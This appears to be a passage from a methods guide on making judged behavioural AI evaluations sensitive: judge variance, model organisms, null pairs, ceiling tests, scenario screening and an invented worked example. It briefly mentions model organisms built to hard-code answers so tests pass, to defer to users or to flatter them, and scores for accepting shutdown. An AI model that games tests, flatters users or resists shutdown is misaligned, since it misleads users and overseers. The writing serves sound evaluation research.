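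Every judge needed only one or two scorings of the essays to reach a repeatability of 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But on three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's scores were further from the human marks than a second trained person's were. Averaging more calls to the same judge would make its score steadier but would not remove this error.

### Telling an insensitive judge from an easy test

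If nearly every score is high, either the responses are good or the judge gives high scores to everything. Evaluators can find out which by having the same judge use the same rubric to score responses known to be worse.

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) ran this check in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*. They had mostly asked judges to score human-written texts, such as reference translations, and the scores bunched near the top of a 1-to-5 scale. They then gave three of the judges weaker translations and summaries written by AI systems.

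| Judge | Human texts: mean | Human texts: standard deviation | AI outputs: mean | AI outputs: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.35 | 0.68 | 3.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.42 | 0.61 | 3.35 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.31 | 0.72 | 3.32 | 1.18 |

The mean score fell and the standard deviation rose for all three judges. Some increase in spread was likely, because scores nearer the middle of a scale have more room to vary. But the spread also rose as a share of the largest standard deviation possible at each mean, from 46% to 75% for Aya and by smaller amounts for the two Qwen judges. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the high scores came from the choice of texts, not from the judges' inability to distinguish quality.

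That conclusion holds for large differences in quality. The check rules out a judge that gives every response a high score, but a judge could pass it and still rank responses of similar quality poorly. On a set of translations that people had rated one by one, the judges' scores had rank correlations of only 0.22 to 0.46 with the human ratings.

A tester can do the same for a behavioural dimension with a few dozen responses, for example by editing good responses so that some flatter the user slightly and others grossly. If the scores for both kinds fall, the original scenarios were probably easy for the models. If only the grossly flattering responses score lower, the judge is too coarse to separate models that differ slightly. If no scores change, the problem is in the judge, the rubric or the code that reads the scores.

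### Why more scenarios don't remove a judge's preferences

Even a sensitive judge may score one model higher than other judges would. *Ask Which, Not How Good* measures how much this limits a test. Anand starts by writing each score as a sum of effects:

$$X_{sijr} = \mu + (\nu_i + \nu_j + \nu_{ij}) + \nu_s + \nu_{si} + \nu_{sj} + \nu_{sij} + \nu_{r(sij)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $s$ is the system (a model with a particular prompt configuration), $i$ is the scenario, $j$ is the judge and $r$ is the repeated judgment. Each effect has a variance, and the table shows what happens to that variance when all systems are tested on the same scenarios and scored by the same judges.

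| Effect | Meaning | Role in comparing systems |
|---|---|---|
| $\nu_s$ | Some systems are better | The signal |
| $\nu_i$, $\nu_j$, $\nu_{ij}$ | Some scenarios are harder, some judges harsher, and some judges harsher on certain scenarios | Cancels |
| $\nu_{si}$ | A system does unusually well on certain scenarios | Shrinks with more scenarios |
| $\nu_{sj}$ | A judge favours a certain system | Shrinks only with more judges |
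| $\nu_{sij}$ | A judge favours a system on a certain scenario | Shrinks with more of either |
| $\nu_{r(sij)}$ | A judge's score changes on repetition | Shrinks with more scenarios, judges or repeats |

With $n_i$ scenarios, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ repeats, the error variance of a system's mean is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_r}{n_j}\right)$$

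Here $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between repeated judgments. The number of scenarios divides the terms in brackets but not the first term. Suppose a judge scores one model 0.3 points higher than other judges would because of the model's style. The judge's quirks on single scenarios raise some scores and lower others, so they average out. The extra 0.3 points are in every score the model gets, so they remain after 10,000 scenarios.

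With one judge and unlimited scenarios, every other error term disappears, and reliability approaches

$$\text{reliability limit} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

The algebra is standard in educational testing. Anand's contribution was to measure the terms for judged benchmarks. He had nine judges score each answer from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) three times on a scale of 0 to 5. Six of the judges were current models from two developers. The other three were an outdated model, a deliberately weak one, and a second copy, from another provider, of one of the six.

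| Prompt set | Limit with nine judges | Limit with six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine-judge panel) | Judges needed for 0.8 (six current judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's screened prompts | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 prompts and three repeats. The six-judge figures are the better guide to current practice, as Anand acknowledges, because few testers would choose a judge they knew to be weak. If scores and errors are roughly normal, a limit of 0.600 means that one judge with unlimited prompts would put two randomly chosen systems in the same order as the average of all such judges 78% of the time. At 0.798, it would do so 85% of the time.

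Anand's published figures for MT-Bench with nine judges are enough to work out the individual terms. The standard deviation is about 0.21 points for the systems' true means and about 0.17 for a judge's bias for or against a particular system. The table shows what different designs would achieve with one judgment per answer.

| Judges | Prompts | Reliability | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
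| 1 | 30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 30 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

Using ten times as many prompts helps much less than going from one judge to five. The number of prompts still matters, because having too few limits even a perfect panel of judges. Anand calculates that the best split on MT-Bench is 30 prompts and four judges for a budget of 120 judgments per system, and 108 prompts and ten judges for a budget of 1,080. At every budget he examined, it was best to have each judge score each answer only once.

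The extra judges need to be different models. When Anand added a second copy of the same judge from another provider, the two copies disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as distinct current judges did. Among five open-weight judges, those from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as those from the same family, after he adjusted for how widely each judge used the scale.

### What a single judge does to the error bars

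A tester with only one judge can't tell from their own data how much of the spread in the systems' mean scores comes from the judge's preferences, because that spread looks the same as real differences between systems. With 300 MT-Bench prompts and one judge, reliability calculated from that judge's scores alone would be about 0.97, but it is 0.58 when the calculation allows for the choice of judge.

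The usual bootstrap, which resamples only the prompts, also misses the error that comes from the choice of judge. When Anand used it, the margins of error were 0.34 to 0.49 points. When the choice of judge was counted as a source of error, the gaps needed for significance were 0.58 to 1.24 points with 30 prompts, one judge and one judgment per answer. The usual bootstrap therefore understated the uncertainty by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

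Anand calls these gaps minimum detectable differences, but he calculates them by multiplying the standard error of the difference by 1.96. Using the sample-size formula's multiplier of 2.80 would make them 43% larger.

Published improvements are often smaller than this. Anand collected 60 from papers that used judged benchmarks and converted them to the 0-to-5 scale. The median was 0.28 points. Seventeen were on MT-Bench, and all 17 were below 0.54 points, the smallest significant difference with the benchmark's full set of 80 prompts.

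That comparison is somewhat unfair to the papers, because the thresholds come from the nine-judge panel and a general-purpose rubric, while the papers used their own judges and rubrics. Most of the 60 improvements were also on benchmarks Anand never measured.

The judge term counts as error only when a paper makes a claim that readers will expect another competent judge to agree with, such as that its model is better or flatters users less. If the paper claims only that the model scores higher under one named judge, that judge's preferences are part of what is being measured.

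Comparing these thresholds in points across benchmarks can also mislead, because a compressed scale makes them look small. Anand's screened prompts have the largest threshold, 1.24 points, but the systems' means span 2.63 points on them, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench. In standard deviations between systems, the threshold is 1.77 for the screened prompts and 2.67 for MT-Bench, so the screened prompts separate systems better.

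### Other rubrics, pairwise judging and human raters

The reliability limit depends on how the tester asks the judge for a score. Anand repeated the MT-Bench experiment with the benchmark's own template, which uses a 1-to-10 scale and gives the judge reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. On the same 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight judges, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. (This 0.798 matches the six-judge figure by coincidence.) The experiment changed the wording, the scale and the reference answers together, so it doesn't show which helped. A behavioural test has no reference answers in the usual sense, but a description of good and bad responses for each scenario may play a similar role.

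Asking judges which of two answers is better raised the limit much further, to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. Judges apparently agree on which of two answers is better even when they disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4.

Pairwise judging is also biased by answer order. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so putting every system first doesn't cancel it. A tester has to run both orders and average the results.

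A high limit means only that adding prompts will keep reducing the error, which can still be large. With one judge and both orders, a difference had to reach 19.1 points to be significant with 30 prompts, and 10.1 points with 500. The median gain in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand found was 7.0 points.

Another drawback of pairwise judging for behavioural evaluations is that it produces a winner even when both models encourage a user's delusion. It can rank models on a dimension, but developers need a score against a fixed standard to know whether the behaviour is acceptable.

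Replacing the AI judges with people would not solve the problem. Anand compared AI and human raters on SummEval, a set of news summaries by 16 systems that experts and crowd workers had rated. He divided the variance from raters favouring particular systems by the variance between systems. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers, which limits reliability to about 0.88 to 0.93, 0.75 and 0.60 respectively. SummEval is an old dataset and the comparison covers one dimension, so the AI judges' advantage may not carry over to subtler behaviour.

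A high reliability limit shows that judges agree with one another, not that their scores are correct. On the public benchmarks, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems, and Anand's calculation counts all of it as signal. On SummEval, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with the experts' ordering of the systems rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

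Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern on all seven of their test sets with graded scales. On the learners' essays, average agreement was 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 between the judges and the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding more judges of this kind would make the average score steadier but would not remove the errors they share.

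## Checking a test on models known to differ, and restoring spread

Running the test on models whose behaviour the tester already knows is a more direct check than measuring agreement among judges. If two models that behave differently get the same score, something in the test is obscuring the difference.

Researchers usually have to build such models. A model organism, named after the mice and fruit flies used in biology, is a model deliberately given a trait through training or instructions. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that it must reliably show the trait when compared with its base model, and must stay about as capable. The first requirement matters here because a model organism that never acquired its trait would tie with its base model, and so would one that has the trait if the test cannot detect it.

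### Bloom's ten quirks

Gupta and colleagues made ten model organisms for Bloom by writing system prompts that each gave a Claude model one quirk. They used Claude Sonnet 4, or Claude Sonnet 3.7 if Sonnet 4 already had the quirk. For each quirk, they generated 50 transcripts with the model organism and 50 with the same model without the system prompt, and repeated this three times. They hid the quirk's instructions from the judge and from the model that ran the conversations, so the judge had to base its scores on the behaviour.

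Bloom separated the two versions on nine of the ten quirks. Anthropic's chart of the results includes these elicitation rates, where a range covers runs with and without example transcripts in the seed:

| Quirk | Unprompted model | Model organism |
|---|---|---|
| Defending inanimate objects | Near 0% | 68–72% |
| Deferring to users | About 0% | 43–45% |
| Hard-coding answers to pass software tests | About 39% | 86–87% |
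| Self-promotion (with examples) | About 65% | About 57% |

The model organism scored slightly lower than the unprompted model on self-promotion, but with 150 transcripts each, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the unprompted model promoted itself about as often as the model organism, so there was no gap to detect. Without that reading, the similar scores would have looked like a fault in the test.

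The model that runs the conversations can also hide a real difference. For three of the quirks, Gupta and colleagues had four models run the same scenarios and kept Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge. One quirk was "increasing pep", in which the tested model grows more enthusiastic as the conversation goes on. The two versions' average presence scores differed by about 6 points with most of the four models, but by only about 1 point with GPT-5. The judge and the tested models were the same, so GPT-5's conversations must have failed to bring the quirk out.

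### Whether small differences would show

A test that detects a model defending the feelings of furniture in 70% of conversations may still miss a model that flatters users slightly more than other models do, partly because the sample is too small. With 150 transcripts per model, the sample-size formula gives a minimum detectable difference of about 16 percentage points for rates near 50%. The first three gaps in the table are all above 40 points, but most of the GPT models in Bloom's published results were within 8 points of one another on self-preferential bias.

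The model organisms were also unusually easy to recognise. Gupta and colleagues prompted them with the same description of the behaviour that they gave Bloom, so each one acted out the description that the scenarios and the judge relied on. A model that acquires an unwanted behaviour by accident in training may show it in ways the description doesn't cover.

Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias. A study that compares very sick patients with very healthy volunteers makes a diagnostic test look better than it will be on the ambiguous cases in a clinic. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, in which such studies overestimated diagnostic performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population.

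The remedy is to include milder cases. *An Empirical Review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* does this for ANIMA, under its earlier name, using several versions of the open model Qwen3-32B. One system prompt made the model an "orthodox Cartesian dualist", who thinks animals have no minds, and another made it an antispeciesist, who rejects discrimination by species. For a milder version, the author trained the model to give the antispeciesist's answers without a system prompt. The training only partly worked. The trained model expressed the antispeciesist view in 4 of 9 replies to new statements of the kind used in training.

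| Version of Qwen3-32B | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted dualist | 0.56 | 0.53–0.58 |
| Unmodified | 0.79 | 0.78–0.80 |
| Trained antispeciesist | 0.82 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Prompted antispeciesist | 0.84 | 0.83–0.86 |

The benchmark ranked the versions correctly, and even the small difference between 0.79 and 0.82 was statistically significant. This is much better evidence of sensitivity than a comparison of the two extremes. However, the intervals come from 20 runs of the same 26 questions, so they don't show that the difference would hold on new questions. The scores also cluster near the top of the scale: the unmodified model often recommended animal products without qualification, yet it scored only 0.05 below the committed antispeciesist version.

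Training can also produce large differences. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, which introduced ANIMA, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associate AI with compassion. It scored 77%, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. A tester could stop that further training at several points to get a series of progressively milder model organisms, but someone would have to read the responses to know whether the trait had gone or had only become too weak for the test to detect.

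### Pairs with no true difference

A tester should also check that the test doesn't find differences where none exist. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand took twelve systems and generated two more sets of responses from each under identical settings. Any two sets from one system form a null pair, whose true difference is zero. The usual judging protocol found a significant difference in 2.5% of null pairs, below the 5% that a 95% test allows. Three sets per system give at most 36 null pairs, so the rate is only roughly known.

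A low false-positive rate is not evidence that a test is sensitive. A judge that gives every response 0.8 would never produce a false difference, but it would also miss every real one. Null pairs (pairs of models with no real difference) are therefore informative only alongside model organisms (models deliberately trained to differ in a known way).

Null pairs also can't reveal a judge's preference for one model's style, because both members of the pair write in the same style. A tester could check for this preference by having another model reword a set of responses without changing what they advise or refuse, then scoring both versions. A consistent gap between the scores would mean the judge is rewarding the wording.

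### Finding the highest score a model can reach

ANIMA also uses "ceiling tests", in which the system prompt tells the model the judge's criteria. The score shows roughly how high that model can get. According to UK AISI, this limit differs between models, so testers should measure it for their own models.

A ceiling test helps to interpret a low score. ANIMA's four published models all scored low on citing scientific evidence about animals' capacities. If their scores rose to nearly 1 once they knew the criterion, it would mean that they can cite such evidence but do not by default. If the scores stayed low, either the models could not cite it or the judge was not giving them credit when they did.

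Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models' emotional support on a 10-point scale in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on knowing when not to give advice, but its average over all nine dimensions was only 0.32 points lower, which almost hid the change. Instructing GPT-5 to listen and not to solve the problem raised its score on that dimension by 3.46 points, so the model could hold back but usually didn't.

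The limit depends on how much of the rubric the prompt reveals. In a comment on Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, a developer reports that models given the rubric "can score near 100%". Qwen3-32B reached 0.84 when its prompt told it only to be an antispeciesist.

A ceiling test doesn't help when scores are already at the top, as on ANIMA's control questions. The tester instead needs a model instructed to break the criteria. If that model also scores high, the problem is in the test.

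### Keeping the scenarios that separate models

Once a tester knows that the judge can detect the behaviour, the next step is to choose better scenarios. Anand wrote 71 prompts meant to expose differences between systems, such as requests with a false premise or with several conflicting constraints. He ran five systems on them twice and had GPT-4.1 score the responses from 0 to 5. He then kept the 38 prompts on which the variance between systems was at least 1.0, and used 30 of them in the main study. The screening took 720 calls.

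In the main study, the between-system variance was 0.456 on the screened prompts and 0.044 on MT-Bench. GPT-4.1 was not a judge in that study, so its scoring preferences alone do not explain the difference. The share of variance due to systems was 3.16 times as large on the screened prompts as on MT-Bench with OpenAI's judges, and 3.82 times as large with Anthropic's.

Anand also split the systems into random halves and ranked the prompts by how well they separated the systems in each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.757, compared with 0.597 for MT-Bench and 0.551 for Arena-Hard. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but the same model could appear in both halves with different prompt configurations, so the figure probably overstates how well the ranking would carry over to new models.

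Screening had a cost as well. The variance between systems on a single scenario contains more than the differences a tester wants:

$$\text{variance on one scenario} = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{si}^2 + \text{judge effects and noise}$$

Choosing scenarios with a high total raises both the signal, $\sigma_s^2$, and the variance from systems doing unusually well or badly on particular scenarios, $\sigma_{si}^2$. On the screened prompts $\sigma_{si}^2$ was 0.474, compared with 0.286 on MT-Bench, so the systems' ranking changed between some prompts. The smallest significant gap, relative to the spread between systems, was still larger than on Arena-Hard, which Anand had not screened.

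Item discrimination, an older measure from educational testing, avoids this problem. It is the correlation, across models, between the score on one scenario and the total score on all the others:

$$r_i = \text{corr}\left(x_i,\; \sum_{k \ne i} x_k\right)$$

A scenario gets a negative value if the generally worse models do better on it, however much the scores vary. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculates this value for questions in two knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. One MMLU question had a value of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative. The MMLU-Pro estimates, based on 122 models, stayed fairly stable when the analysis left out one developer's models at a time.

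Few behavioural evaluations cover that many models. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.96. A tester with this few models would do better to run each scenario several times and keep the scenarios where the same models consistently score higher.

### Making scenarios harder

If nearly every model passes every scenario, there is nothing to select, and the tester has to write harder scenarios. MANTA does this by extending the conversation. Luong and colleagues tested seven models on about 1,088 five-turn conversations each. In the first turn, a user asks an everyday question that bears on an animal's welfare without mentioning it, such as which bark collar to buy. The second turn raises the issue openly, so that the model takes a position. In the last three turns, the user argues against that position, for instance by saying that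 most people don't worry about such things or that higher standards would ruin farmers. Every model faces the same plan of arguments.

The judge scores the first turn for whether the model brings up welfare unprompted, and the last three for whether it keeps to its position. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Turn | Lowest model | Highest model | Range | Range without Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
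| 1 | 0.365 | 0.579 | 0.214 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.779 | 0.391 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0.294 | 0.753 | 0.459 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.748 | 0.504 | 0.386 |

The first turn is scored with its own rubric, so pressure may not explain all of the increase from turn 1 to turn 3. The increase from turn 3 to turn 5 is better evidence of pressure's effect because the rubric stays the same. Over those turns, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 0.03 points and Mistral Small lost 0.17.

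Four of the seven models had a different rank under pressure than in the first turn. Gemini Flash Lite fell from fifth to last, and Mistral Small rose from last to fifth. Some of this may be noise, since Mistral Small was only 0.006 points behind the next model in the first turn. But the ranks also changed because the first-turn score measures whether a model notices a problem, while the score under pressure measures whether it holds its position on it.

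The scores are less reliable than they might seem from the large number of conversations. Three experts rated 40 of Claude Opus 4.7's conversations. The judge's scores had a rank correlation with theirs of 0.61 for the first turn and 0.47 for the pressure turns, where the judge also scored 0.27 points higher on average. The experts agreed even less with one another, with an average correlation of 0.21.

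The judge's generosity matters because the models had different judges. GPT-5.4 scored Claude Opus 4.7, to avoid having a Claude model judge another, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the other six. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 0.096 points under pressure, but that lead could disappear if Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much stricter than GPT-5.4. The table therefore includes the range among the six models that share a judge, and that range also widens under pressure.

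### The objection to choosing scenarios for spread

Choosing scenarios because they separate models changes what the test measures. Suppose models A and B face 1,000 ordinary scenarios. Both fail the same 10, A alone fails another 20, and B alone fails another 30, so their failure rates are 3% and 4%. If the tester keeps only the 50 scenarios on which they differ, the rates become 40% and 60%, which no longer show how often either model fails in ordinary use.

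The wider gap adds no evidence either. A paired test depends only on the split of 20 to 30, which the selection doesn't change and which is not statistically significant. Some of the 50 scenarios will also have separated the models by luck, so the gap should shrink on a fresh run. Huang and colleagues measured this kind of shrinkage when they tried adding dimensions to their test. The gains in separation were about eight times larger on the data used to choose the dimensions than on new data.

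Anand accepts the objection, calling the screened set a measuring instrument whose prompts do not represent any distribution of tasks. The usual reply is to keep a representative set for estimating how common a behaviour is, much as OpenAI does, and a screened set for ranking models. A tester could also use one set for both purposes. From Anand's 71 prompts, they could keep all 38 that passed the screening and a random 11 of the 33 that failed, counting each of those 11 three times. The weighted average then estimates the score on the whole pool, though weighting can't make the pool representative.

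A ranking on scenarios chosen because models disagree on them may not match the ranking in ordinary use, where most scenarios are easier. Which scenarios are chosen also depends on the models used for screening, and Anand's screened prompts separated the frontier models poorly.

Screening would also discard scenarios that every current model passes, though these would catch a future model that fails. Some writers on educational testing have argued that a criterion-referenced test, which compares people with a fixed standard rather than with one another, needs no variance in its items. Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, calls this a mistake because it evaluates items by the statistics of a sample. By the same reasoning, a scenario that every current model passes is worth keeping in a safety test if a model organism fails it.

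Huang and colleagues guard against choosing for spread alone by multiplying four measures, each between 0 and 1:

$$F = \text{discrimination} \times \text{reliability} \times \text{transfer} \times \text{orthogonality}$$

Transfer is how well the results hold on scenarios from a topic left out of the selection, and orthogonality is how little the dimensions duplicate one another. A dimension that separates models only on the scenarios used to choose it lowers the product. The search expanded the test from seven dimensions to eleven. The model organisms' scores then matched 13 of 16 predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both proposed the new dimensions and was the main judge, so the search may favour dimensions that are easy for it to score.

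### What to do when every standard error is near zero

The table below shows invented scores for three models on five dimensions, each with 100 graded scenarios run once. Scores go from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Model A | Model B | Model C | Standard error of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Warmth | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
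| Avoiding flattery | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

1. Check that the scores are real. Compare the judge's written verdicts with the recorded numbers, and look for the other causes of false zeros. On accepting shutdown, the verdicts range from 0.5 to 1, but the parser recorded each one as 0. After the repair, the models score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, again with standard errors of 0.01.

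2. Compare the means. On candour, neighbouring models are about 11 standard errors of the difference apart, so the test separates them despite the tiny errors. The repaired shutdown scores also separate all three. For both dimensions, the tester only has to read some responses to make sure that the judge is rewarding the behaviour and not the style. The other three dimensions need more work.

3. Run a model organism with instructions to behave badly, and read its transcripts to confirm that it does. It scores 0.40 on warmth and 0.30 on refusing dangerous requests, so the test can detect bad behaviour on both. On avoiding flattery it still scores 0.80, although its transcripts are full of flattery. If they had contained none, the fault would lie in the instructions or the conversations, but here it lies with the judge or the rubric.

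4. Repair the judging before adding scenarios. For flattery, the tester rewrites the rubric with examples of mild and gross flattery, or switches to pairwise judging if only the ranking matters. With the new rubric, the model organism drops to 0.20 and the three models score 0.85, 0.78 and 0.66.

5. Try a milder model organism and a null pair. A slightly cold version of model A scores 0.66 on warmth, 0.05 below the original, which is about 3.5 standard errors of the difference. Two separate runs of model A score 0.71 and 0.70. The test can therefore detect a fairly small difference in warmth, and the three models are closer together than that. Detecting a gap of 0.02 reliably would take about 400 scenarios if the errors are independent, so the tester first has to decide whether such a gap matters.

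6. Write harder scenarios for any dimension still at the end of the scale. On refusing dangerous requests, the tester adds several turns of pressure, and the scores become 0.97, 0.88 and 0.71. If the models had still tied, the tester could report that they all refuse reliably under the kinds of pressure tested.

7. Confirm the new differences on scenarios that played no part in the repairs. Publish the results on the original scenarios as well, with the corrected scoring, because the harder ones can't show how often a model would comply with an ordinary dangerous request. For that, the 100 original scenarios without a failure give an upper bound of about 3%.
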